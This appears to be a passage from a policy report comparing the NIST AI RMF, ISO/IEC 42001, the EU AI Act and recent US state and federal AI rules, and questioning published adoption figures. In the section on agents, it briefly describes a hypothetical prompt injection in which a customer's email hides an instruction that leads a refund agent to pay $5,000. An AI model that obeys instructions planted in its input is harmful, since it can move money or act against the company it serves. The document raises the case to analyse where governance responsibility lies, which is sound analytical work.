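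Microsoft's crosswalk matches MANAGE 4.3 to three parts of ISO/IEC 42001, which cover inputs to management reviews, information for interested parties, and the operation and monitoring of the system. It leaves out B.8.4, "Communication of incidents", which has the organisation plan how to tell users about incidents. Oddly, it lists B.8.4 beside MEASURE 2.1, which concerns the documentation of test sets and metrics. The crosswalk gives no reasons, so this may be a slip or a considered choice. B.8.4 also appears beside two other subcategories, so a company that read the whole table would find it, but one that looked up only MANAGE 4.3 would miss the most relevant control.

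Dhiman matches this subject to Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act, which require the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if the system may have caused a death. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules in 2026, and they now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

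Suppose the electricity company operated in the EU after those dates, and its chatbot answered the customer with the sparking meter by talking about tariffs, which led to a fire that injured someone. Under the AI RMF, the company would decide when to tell its supplier and the affected customers. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it would follow its communication plan, and an auditor could later check whether it had. Under the AI Act, the duty to report the incident under Article 73 would depend on whether the chatbot is on the list of high-risk uses. It probably isn't, since it only answers customers, so nobody might have to report the incident despite the injury. A model used as a safety component in running the grid would be on the list, and its provider would have to report a serious incident.

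### An attempt to reconcile the three

Dhiman compared the roles, duties, ideas of risk and required records in the three official texts and sorted the shared material into eight domains, such as human oversight and data governance. Each control in the resulting scheme links to its source provisions and supporting evidence. A bank could then write one report on bias in its credit-scoring model and file it under all three texts.

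However, the bank couldn't draw a single conclusion from the three texts. The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, but the bank's own assessment under the AI RMF might find that little risk remains once its safeguards are in place. Dhiman would have the bank record both results, so that a low-risk finding never cancels a legal duty. He also warns that ISO/IEC 42001 certification, unlike conformity with a harmonised standard, creates no presumption of compliance with the Act.

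Dhiman is the sole author, and his two worked examples, the credit-scoring model and a system that decides which medical scans a radiologist sees first, are hypothetical. No organisation has tried the scheme in a study, so the promised reduction in duplicated work is a prediction, which he acknowledges and proposes to test by measurement. Some of his sources are vendors' guides, and some of his citations don't support his claims. He cites articles from 2016 and 2021 for the three-year life of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the standard didn't exist then. The figure matches ISO's other management standards and is very likely right. The most useful part of the paper, its distinction between shared evidence and separate conclusions, doesn't depend on these citations.

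### Scoring the security gaps

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, looked for weaknesses in the texts rather than matches between them. Five researchers went line by line through three documents: the AI RMF; the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO); and the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist that an EU expert group published in 2020. They recorded a "security concern" wherever following a recommendation as written could weaken security.

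They found 136 concerns and gave each a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4. Multiplying the two gives a risk score, so a concern rated likely (4) and critical (3) scores 12 out of a possible 20. The average score was 10.5 for the AI RMF, 10.1 for the ICO toolkit and 9.2 for ALTAI, which is a small difference on this scale.

The best-known result, from Madhavan and colleagues, is that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. They kept that figure when they revised the paper in July 2025. It is supposed to be the share of concerns they rated high or extremely high, but their counts give different figures.

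| | Concerns | High or extremely high | Share from these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

The paper's discussion gives yet another figure for the AI RMF, 56.41%. If the counts are right, the three texts are almost level, and the ICO toolkit no longer looks weak.

The name "unaddressed" is also misleading, because the researchers applied it to every problem they found in the AI RMF's text and rated as serious. They did not check how many attacks from a list of known ones the framework covers. Under their method, a framework whose only flaw was serious would score 100%, while one with fifty moderate flaws would score zero.

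Two of Madhavan and colleagues' other measures have worse problems. One averages the shares of total risk that come from each cause, such as vague wording. The shares add up to 1, so the average is always one divided by the number of causes. The AI RMF and the ICO toolkit each have four causes, so they score 0.25. ALTAI has three, so it scores 0.33, which Madhavan and colleagues interpret as a sign of concentrated weakness.

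The other measure is supposed to show exposure to attack. It multiplies each cause's share of concerns by its share of risk, then adds up the results. The total mostly shows how far the concerns cluster under one cause. ALTAI scores highest, at 0.51, because 19 of its 28 concerns are "under-defined processes". A text with a single trivial concern would score 1, the maximum.

The list of concerns is more useful than the scores. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern, with a reliability statistic between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 78 concerns in the AI RMF, 32 are processes without enough detail, 20 are ambiguous terms, 16 involve weak protection of data and 10 are controls that nobody could enforce as written. For example, the researchers found no definition of "acceptable limits" and no frequency for "regular tracking". They also found too little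 guidance on protecting sensitive data that an organisation breaks down by group. An employer that checks a hiring tool for racial bias needs records of applicants' race, and those records are a target for theft. Four industry experts reviewed some of the concerns and rejected nine of those about the AI RMF because they judged that competent staff could handle them safely.

The audit's fairness to a voluntary outcome framework depends on how an organisation uses the framework. NIST leaves particular security controls to other documents, such as SP 800-53, so a reader who counts missing details will find many. A reader will also find more to object to in a longer text. The audit assumes that an organisation follows the text exactly and does nothing else, but a bank, for example, would already have rules on who can open its databases. Madhavan and colleagues accept that the three frameworks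 may achieve what they were written to do. Their audit is aimed at organisations that treat the frameworks as security guides. It is a good warning to those organisations but a poor basis for ranking the frameworks.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) makes the related criticism that an organisation can follow the AI RMF completely and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. This is slightly overstated, since MANAGE 1.1 and MEASURE 2.6 both call for a judgment on this. But the organisation makes that judgment itself, so the disagreement is over who should decide. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which deals only with advanced, high-risk AI, would ideally have a regulator review the evidence. NIST couldn't do that under its present powers, even if it rewrote the framework.

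### General-purpose models

Much of the AI RMF, especially the Map function, depends on knowing what a system is for. The electricity company knows this about its chatbot, but the developer of the underlying model can't know it for every customer, since the same model may also write software and summarise medical notes. The developer knows much more than the company about the model's training and dangerous abilities. Each therefore lacks information it needs to estimate the risk.

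Before NIST had finished AI RMF 1.0, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) proposed that NIST develop a fuller set of controls, including independent audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and monitoring of systems that continue to learn. The finished version covers some of these in general terms, and NIST's Generative AI Profile later added more specific actions.

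A group at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a fuller adaptation, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). A foundation model is a large model that others build products on. The profile is mainly for developers of the most capable models. It keeps NIST's four functions, so a developer can use it alongside the AI RMF.

The Berkeley group tested an early version of the profile on models that companies had already released, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, using public information. This kind of trial can show whether the guidance is clear enough to apply and where developers disclose too little, but not whether a developer that had used the profile from the start would have built a safer model. An outsider also can't distinguish a test the developer skipped from one it ran and kept private.

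### Agents and incidents

The division of knowledge between a model's supplier and the company using it is more serious with agents because they act. Suppose the electricity company's new agent can issue refunds, and a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to pay $5,000. The supplier may know how often such instructions succeed, while the company knows that any refund above $200 needs a manager's approval.

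*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares texts from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada on who has final authority over an agent's actions. Wang finds that the EU gives the most weight to the supplier, while NIST leaves most decisions to the organisation that uses the system. He would let that organisation decide on particular actions, because it knows the context and bears the consequences, but would let suppliers restrict dangerous capabilities. The refund case supports this division. Wang is also promoting his own scheme for approving and recording agents' actions, and his labels for each jurisdiction are his own interpretation. The AI RMF is compatible with his approach, but it has no procedure for deciding which of an agent's actions need approval.

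*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda that ranks work on AI security standards seventh for cost-effectiveness, says standards for agents also need to cover whether an agent keeps to its task, what it may execute and how agents communicate with each other. Outside groups have begun to fill this gap. Dhiman cites a 2026 profile for agents from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the Berkeley group has also written one.

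NIST has started to work on how to respond to AI incidents. In May 2026, it held a workshop on the subject with more than 400 participants and published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report (IR) 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The proposed work includes an update to SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and better ways to collect evidence and share information. NIST also wants to clarify what developers, deployers and users should each do.

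This would help the electricity company. After a wrongful refund, the company would have the customer's email, but the supplier might be the only one with the records needed to explain why the model followed the email's instructions. MANAGE 4.3 tells the company to communicate about the incident but gives it no right to those records.

IR 8621 reports what participants said and suggests future work, so it does not set a procedure yet. The plans may also omit some harms. Slides from the workshop, NIST's *AI Incident Management*, describe one stream of work on attacks and another on misuse and malfunction. The second stream concentrates on national security and public safety, so a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of people might not fall under either.

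### Who should settle questions of fairness and rights

NIST and the standards bodies could fill many of these gaps by writing more detailed text, but some critics don't want them to do so where the missing detail is a judgment about fairness or rights. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued this about the draft AI Act in 2021. They expected European standards bodies to do much of the real rule-making, even though these bodies had little experience of fundamental rights and public-interest groups had little influence in them.

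The objection is that membership is uneven and that some of the choices are political. A large company can pay an engineer to attend years of meetings, while a tenants' association usually can't. An engineer can calculate how many able applicants a hiring tool rejects, but has no special authority to decide how many rejections are acceptable, or whether equal selection rates matter more than equal error rates. Better representation would help with the uneven membership, but it wouldn't settle who should make the political choices, because even a well-balanced committee isn't accountable to voters.

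The usual reply is that standards can set the methods and leave the thresholds to law. Engineers would specify how to calculate each fairness measure, and a legislature would decide which one applies and how large a gap is lawful. Some existing standards already work roughly this way. ISO/IEC TS 4213 sets no minimum score for classifiers, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the meaning of high risk to context, contracts or law.

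This division of labour is sensible, but the choice of method is still political. Suppose a standard tells employers to compare selection rates by sex and, separately, by age. An employer has 100 applicants in each of four groups and selects 40 younger men, 20 older men, 20 younger women and 40 older women. The selection rate is 30% for men, women, younger applicants and older applicants alike. The report shows no gap, although older men are half as likely to be selected as younger men. The committee set no threshold, but its choice of comparisons determined what a court or legislature would see.

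Leaving thresholds to law also works only if a law sets them. If the US government succeeds in withdrawing the four-fifths rule, an employer that follows the AI RMF would choose its own threshold, with no committee involved.

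## How laws, regulators and contracts use the frameworks

The main American laws and policies on AI require an organisation to have a process, reward it for having one or make it publish one, and a few refer to NIST for the details. They mostly don't fill the gaps in the AI RMF with thresholds of their own, such as a maximum difference in selection rates, although a legislature could. Legal texts are good evidence of what governments ask for, but they can't show what any company does in response.

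| Text | Status on 5 December 2026 | Place of NIST's frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Never enforced; its repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The AI RMF helped to define a duty and a defence |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 | Not named |
| Texas HB 149 (2025) | In force since 1 January 2026 | The Generative AI Profile is part of a defence |
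| California SB 53 (2025) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not named in the duty to describe the use of standards |
| Federal memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Issued in April 2025, with an addition in December 2025 | Following the AI RMF isn't the test of compliance |
| Bank examiners' framework | Issued on 4 November 2026 | Not mentioned in the executive summary |
| EU AI Act (2024) | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Not named; the Act relies on European standards |

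### Colorado's first law

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 in May 2024. The law covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It used NIST's framework in two ways.

One provision required anyone who deployed a high-risk system, apart from some small businesses, to run a risk-management programme. Whether the programme was reasonable depended partly on how it compared with the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework at least as strict as the law.

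The other was a defence. A company could avoid liability if it proved that it had found and corrected a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with one of those frameworks.

Suppose an employer's review found that its tool for ranking welders was marking down applicants over 50. The employer would have needed both to fix the tool and to have records of its own compliance with the AI RMF. It's unclear what those records would have had to contain, because NIST lets users choose among the framework's 72 subcategories. A court would have had to decide how many were enough.

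No court got that far. Polis worried about a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). In August 2025 the state moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, Government Technology reported. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026.

The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. This was the first time federal authorities had joined a suit against a state AI law, according to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*. The department argued that the law's disclosures compelled speech, that its discrimination provisions made companies take account of race and sex, and that compliance was too burdensome, as McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports. Only the last objection relates even loosely to the AI RMF, and it would apply to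 most detailed compliance programmes.

On 27 April a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, would temporarily not enforce the law. The judge didn't decide whether the law was constitutional. Arnold & Porter (2026) explain that enforcement was paused because a replacement bill was likely. Legislators introduced that bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it as SB 26-189 on 14 May.

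The duties in Colorado's 2024 act may technically have applied for the second half of 2026, because the repeal in SB 26-189 takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months after the act's start date. Lawyers nonetheless often describe the act as a law that never took effect, and Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote that it "will not take effect". Whether the duties applied made little practical difference, because only the attorney general could enforce them and, according to Lowenstein Sandler, Attorney General Weiser had confirmed that he would not do so over the summer. Either way, Colorado provides no evidence on whether a legal duty to follow the AI RMF changes what deployers do.

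### Colorado's second law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST or ISO. It drops the risk-management programme, the impact assessments and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining duties are mostly to inform people.

The new act covers automated technology that materially influences a decision about someone's job, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public services. It covers the tool that ranks welders but probably not the electricity company's chatbot, because it excludes customer-service triage and, under certain conditions, systems that only answer questions.

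Before using the tool, the employer must notify applicants. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how to ask for more information, including the tool's developer and version number. The applicant can correct inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have the decision reviewed by a trained person with authority to change it.

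The developer must give the employer documentation on the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. It must also notify the employer of any update likely to materially affect the tool's performance, including a change to the model's parameters or default settings. It must keep version identifiers and changelogs for three years. The electricity company needed such a notice when its supplier replaced the chatbot's model in April.

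The new act also drops the old defence and instead gives companies 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general notifies them, as the legal blog Byte Back explains. Under the 2024 act, a company had a reason to adopt a framework before anything went wrong. Now it can wait until it is notified, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Complying with the new act is no defence under any other law.

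The state has budgeted $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position for the Department of Law's work on the act in its first year. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies failed to correct violations in time. These will be among the first public figures on how a state enforces this kind of law.

The attorney general also has to write detailed rules by 1 January, and published an interim draft in October. Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He objects to a presumption that a tool influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached the same result. He points out that a recruiter who independently agreed with the tool would trigger the presumption.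 The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other groups asked for stronger rules.

The lawsuit may also delay enforcement. The order of 27 April covers "any legislation replacing or amending SB24-205" from the same session, and it protects companies for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The law firms disagree about the deadline for that request. Davis Wright Tremaine put it at 11 June 2026, while McDermott counts 28 days from the final adoption of the rules. On McDermott's reading, the employer could break the new law in January and never face a penalty. Weiser's department seems to expect to enforce the act, since it promised in its October letter to focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

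### Texas and the "most recent version"

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or HB 149, prohibits much less than Colorado's first law did. For example, a company may not develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime. Disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent, so a selection ratio of 0.70 would not be enough to establish a violation. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the company first has 60 days to correct the violation. After that, penalties range from $10,000 for a violation that could have been corrected to $200,000 for one that couldn't, with more for each day a violation continues.

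A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through feedback, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review process. An internal review counts if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version of" NIST's Generative AI Profile or of "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework".

Following the NIST profile isn't enough to be protected under this provision, because the company must also have noticed its violation. A company that finds the violation by testing doesn't need to follow any framework. The provision doesn't require the company to have corrected what it found, though Colorado's did.

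It's also hard to know what counts as substantial compliance with the profile, which contains 212 suggested actions, none compulsory. The electricity company used five of them when it set up its chatbot. The attorney general could point to the other 207, and the company could answer that NIST expects users to choose. The profile is a poor fit for a system that only scores job applicants, because it is about systems that generate content. The deployer of such a system would do better to rely on the AI RMF itself as another recognised framework.

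NIST is revising the AI RMF, but the profile is a separate document, so a new AI RMF wouldn't automatically replace it. The Texas defence refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, so if NIST publishes a new one, the defence will refer to the new text from that day, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

It makes sense to write a law this way because the 2024 profile relies on evidence from the models of its time, and a law tied to that edition would soon reward companies for preparing for old risks. The drawback is that a federal agency can change what earns protection under state law. If NIST removed its suggested actions on bias, a Texas company could stop taking them and keep its defence, whether or not Texans wanted that.

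The act also has no transition period and doesn't specify whether the relevant edition is the one in force at the time of the violation, its discovery or the lawsuit. A company whose records follow the July 2024 edition could argue that it still "substantially" complies with the new one, or that the old edition remains a recognised framework. Both arguments are plausible, but either could fail. The company should at least keep a dated copy of the edition it used, and compare its practices with any new edition soon after NIST publishes it.

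### California makes developers describe their standards

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident in which its model contributes to more than 50 deaths. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices.

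This provision doesn't name NIST or any other standards body. A developer could discuss the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or both, and the law sets no minimum for how much of either it adopts. But the developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and if it doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Specific promises therefore bind a developer much more than vague ones. For example, promising independent testing before every release creates a duty that the AI RMF alone would not.

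California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the verification organisations can assess both systems and models. This could help with a weakness of SB 53, which is that outsiders can read a developer's framework but can't see whether its staff follow it. An auditor could check, but only if the framework's commitments are specific enough to show when they have been broken.

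### Federal agencies and private buyers

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

M-25-21 is strictest about "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including:

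- testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards;
- an impact assessment;
- training and human oversight;
- a way for people to appeal.

An agency that couldn't meet OMB's requirements for an AI system had to stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver. Many of the requirements resemble parts of the AI RMF, but an agency can't satisfy them merely by showing that it follows NIST's framework. They are also firmer than the AI RMF's outcomes, which are optional.

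M-25-22 turns some of these concerns into contract terms. For instance, a supplier may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without explicit consent, and agencies should protect themselves against dependence on one supplier. In December 2025, OMB added M-26-04, which tells agencies to write two "unbiased AI principles," truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into contracts for large language models. Both are harder to measure than an error rate, so a supplier may find it hard to know in advance whether it complies.

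Private buyers can set their own terms. If the electricity company's contract requires its model supplier to "maintain practices aligned with the AI RMF", the term is so loose that the supplier could hardly breach it. A more useful contract would require 30 days' notice of a new model, access to the old version for 90 days after the change, and no more than one unsafe answer per 1,000 on the company's own hazard questions. The AI RMF can help the company's lawyers think of subjects for the contract to cover, but they have to set the time periods and error limit themselves.

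Under Colorado's new law, a contract can't make the developer of a hiring tool pay for an employer's own unlawful discrimination, or make the employer pay for the developer's. A court would divide the fault between them.

### The bank examiners' framework

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. The framework uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, as the September executive order requires, and applies mainly to generative systems and agents. The OCC covers other AI models in separate guidance on model risk.

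The framework has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main idea is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, the electricity company would worry more about its refund agent than about how its chatbot words its answers.

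The executive summary cites the federal definition of AI, the executive order and the OCC's own guidance, but not NIST. The OCC framework still overlaps considerably with NIST's AI RMF. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), its components include an inventory of systems, named owners, testing, monitoring and supplier controls. A bank that already uses the AI RMF would have many of the records an examiner might ask to see.

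The OCC says its framework for bank examiners creates no expectations for banks. Banks don't have to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Most of its sentences about banks use "may" or "could". But banks know that their examiners have read it. In June, Tolomia (2026) cited a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine examination but had not required specific practices.

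A bank's risk appetite is the amount of risk it is willing to take. Banks are not required to define a separate risk appetite for AI, but under the governance component, the board "may establish" one, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. If most large banks do so, the option might become an expectation, and a bank without a separate AI risk appetite may have to explain why.

This has happened before with SR 11-7, American bank regulators' older guidance on model risk. It was officially guidance, but as an opinion piece in American Banker notes, the Government Accountability Office concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress a chance to overturn new rules. The OCC's disclaimers are more explicit this time, but whether the new guidance stays nonbinding in practice depends on what examiners write in their reports, most of which are confidential.

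### How a European standard gains legal force

In the European Union, a technical standard can gain a defined legal effect without becoming compulsory. The process has five steps.

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards that support a law. In May 2023, before the AI Act was final, it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.
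2. A committee of experts from national standards bodies writes a draft. The national bodies then consult the public, comment and vote, and normally vote again on the revised text.
3. The Commission checks whether the finished standard covers what it asked for and what the law requires.
4. If it is satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, there is a presumption that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

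The presumption shifts work from the provider to the authorities. For example, a model for controlling the power grid counts as high-risk. If the company selling it follows a harmonised standard on robustness, an authority that doubts the model has to show what is wrong with it. A company that doesn't follow the standard may still sell the model, but it has to demonstrate by other means that the model is robust enough. The difference is larger for some biometric systems, because a provider that hasn't applied the harmonised standards must have an outside body assess the system.

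Much depends on standards that are late. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, reached the public-enquiry stage in October 2025. That month the two bodies also agreed to let some standards skip the second vote, aiming to finish the main ones by late 2026. None had reached the Official Journal when the EU postponed the rules they were meant to support.

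The start date for the rules on stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products was delayed by a year. The Commission had proposed starting the rules once standards and other support were ready, and no later than the new dates, but the legislators preferred fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin on those dates even if the standards are late again. In that case, the Commission could write its own "common specifications". If it did not, each provider would have to show for itself that its system complies.

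### Voluntary use, safe harbours and mandatory standards

People who want frameworks to stay voluntary argue that AI changes faster than statutes and that a single rule for every company will suit few of them. Crenshaw asks Colorado to keep its rules close to the statute and compatible with businesses' existing compliance programmes. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because it thought a separate state regime would fragment the rules while national and international standards were still developing.

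Colorado's first law supports this view somewhat, since critics called it unworkable and the state abandoned it before enforcing it. But a lawsuit and an executive order also targeted the law, so its failure is stronger evidence of political fragility than of a flawed design. And businesses don't always prefer flexibility. When Colorado's attorney general offered to enforce the new act with discretion, Crenshaw objected that such a policy doesn't bind future decisions and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. The same objection applies to the AI RMF, because a bank that has followed it voluntarily can't be sure that an examiner or a court will be satisfied.

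A safe harbour is meant to offer legal certainty without forcing anyone to adopt a framework. In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball, who later helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, proposed that private bodies certify AI developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that others cause by misusing their models. A safe harbour is attractive because it rewards careful companies and doesn't require legislatures to write technical rules.

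A safe harbour works only if companies face liability they want to avoid and must pass a test that careless companies would fail. Texas provides little of either, because its law mostly covers intentional wrongdoing and a company can't clearly fail a profile made of suggestions. Colorado's 2024 defence would have been worth more because it came with broader liability, but a company couldn't clearly fail the AI RMF either. A safe harbour that required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be easier to check, but it could protect a company that has good management processes and a bad model. That would be worse than having no safe harbour if it left injured people without a remedy.

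One argument for mandatory standards is that the people affected, such as a welder turned down for a job, have no say in which framework an employer uses. Another is that a company that pays for thorough testing may lose business to one that doesn't. EPIC criticises Colorado's new act because it exempts many industries and doesn't let individuals sue. OpenAI, which supported California's auditing laws, has urged Congress to adopt national "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua. A company like OpenAI would also benefit from having one set of rules instead of a different set in each state.

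Europe's experience is the main difficulty for this side. A standard that decides whether a product is lawful has to be precise, and experts from many countries have to agree on it, which has taken years longer than the EU planned. A legislature can wait for the standards, as the EU did, and leave people without the law's protection in the meantime, or it can start without them and leave companies to guess what the law requires. SB 53 avoids the delay by making each developer write and follow its own framework, but this lets each developer decide how demanding its framework will be.

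Mandatory rules look most defensible for duties that anyone can check without a mature science of AI, such as keeping version records, telling customers about a new model and reporting incidents on time. The laws in Colorado and California already require some of this. A binding limit on bias or unsafe answers would do more for the people affected, but legislators would first have to decide how to measure these problems and what level to allow.

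## What surveys and organisations' own reports say about use

Nobody knows how many organisations follow the AI RMF. Figures from the main surveys of 2025 and 2026 range from under 2% to 40%, because some researchers counted public statements while others asked what influenced a company or what its staff had learned. None of the researchers checked internal records such as test reports or launch decisions.

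### The main surveys

Three surveys give figures for the AI RMF. *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, used a language model to search the public documents of 2,972 companies, most of them large, for commitments to a named framework. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes results from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which McKinsey described in *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025) covers what companies teach their development teams.

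Three other surveys covered AI governance more generally. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) comes from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, and Credo AI, which sells governance software. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, published *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). Schellman, which issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, published *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026).

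| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Public documents of 2,972 companies, which could correct the findings | Does the company claim to follow an AI governance framework? | 13% did; of those, 12% named the AI RMF and 10% ISO/IEC standards | The two publishers |
| McKinsey | About 500 organisations, December 2025 to January 2026 | Which laws and standards influence your decisions on responsible AI? | ISO/IEC 42001: 36%; AI RMF: 33% | McKinsey, with Stanford's AI Index |
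| Gradient Flow | 351 people, February to May 2025 | Which laws and standards do your development teams learn about? | AI RMF: 30%, or 40% among technical leaders | Pacific AI, a governance company |
| *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* | More than 670 people in 45 countries, spring 2024 | "Is your organization currently working on AI governance?" | Yes: 77% | IAPP and Credo AI |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 professionals, 2026 | Does your organisation have an AI policy? | Formal and comprehensive: 38%; limited: 30% | ISACA |
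| Schellman | 525 US professionals, April to May 2026 | Could your organisation pass an AI compliance audit today? | Yes: 74% | Schellman |

Apart from the IAPP's, the questions in the table are paraphrases.

### Why the figures differ

The lowest figure for use of the AI RMF comes from public documents. If 13% of 2,972 companies claim to follow a framework and 12% of those name the AI RMF, that is about 46 companies, or 1.6% of the total. By comparison, 53% of the companies that cited any framework cited the EU AI Act.

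Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO also give a conflicting figure of 28.7% for the share of companies that follow a framework, but their sector figures show that this is too high. The three sectors with the highest shares were communications (34%), information technology (27%) and financial companies (24%), while energy had only 3%. Even if every sector without a published figure had matched the financial companies, the overall share would be under 22%.

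The language model recorded only explicit statements in public documents, so a company that applies the AI RMF every day without mentioning it publicly would not be among the 46. Nationality also affects the count, since only 600 of the companies were North American. But even if all 46 were in that group, they would make up only about 8% of it.

McKinsey got a figure about twenty times as high by asking people who were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, or were experts in it. A company with nobody in such a job is unlikely to appear in that sample. A company may also count as influenced by the AI RMF if it borrowed only one idea from it. ISO/IEC 42001's three-point lead is probably too small to show which document has more influence, because only about 500 organisations took part.

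Suppose the electricity company with the chatbot trains its developers on the AI RMF and uses the framework to write its AI policy, but publishes nothing about either. Gradient Flow would count it among the organisations that teach the framework, McKinsey would count it among those that the framework influences, and Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO would find no commitment. All three findings would be correct, but none would show whether the company had tested the chatbot.

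Small changes in a survey question can greatly change the answers. In Gradient Flow's survey, 65% of respondents reported that their organisation trained employees every year in the safe development and use of AI. When the survey listed specific governance practices, only 22% selected regular AI literacy training. Some respondents may see a difference between the two, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 43-point gap.

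People also choose whether to take part. Gradient Flow recruited through newsletters, industry partners and online advertising. IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report* says the IAPP sought responses to its 2025 survey from its own members. People who have never thought about AI governance probably don't belong to the IAPP or read newsletters about it, so these surveys are better evidence about people who already work on governance than about companies in general.

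In ISACA's latest privacy survey, 82% of respondents said they used a framework or law to manage privacy, and 45% named the NIST Privacy Framework. A similarly direct question about the AI RMF would be an improvement, though "use" could still mean anything from reading the document to following all of it. To distinguish these, researchers would have to ask which subcategories an organisation applies to a particular system, and then ask for a record of something it changed as a result.

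### The Fortune 500 claim

The widely repeated claim that 40 to 60% of Fortune 500 companies have adopted the AI RMF appears to have no traceable source. None of the surveys above sampled the Fortune 500, and the figures closest to 40% concern influence or training rather than adoption.

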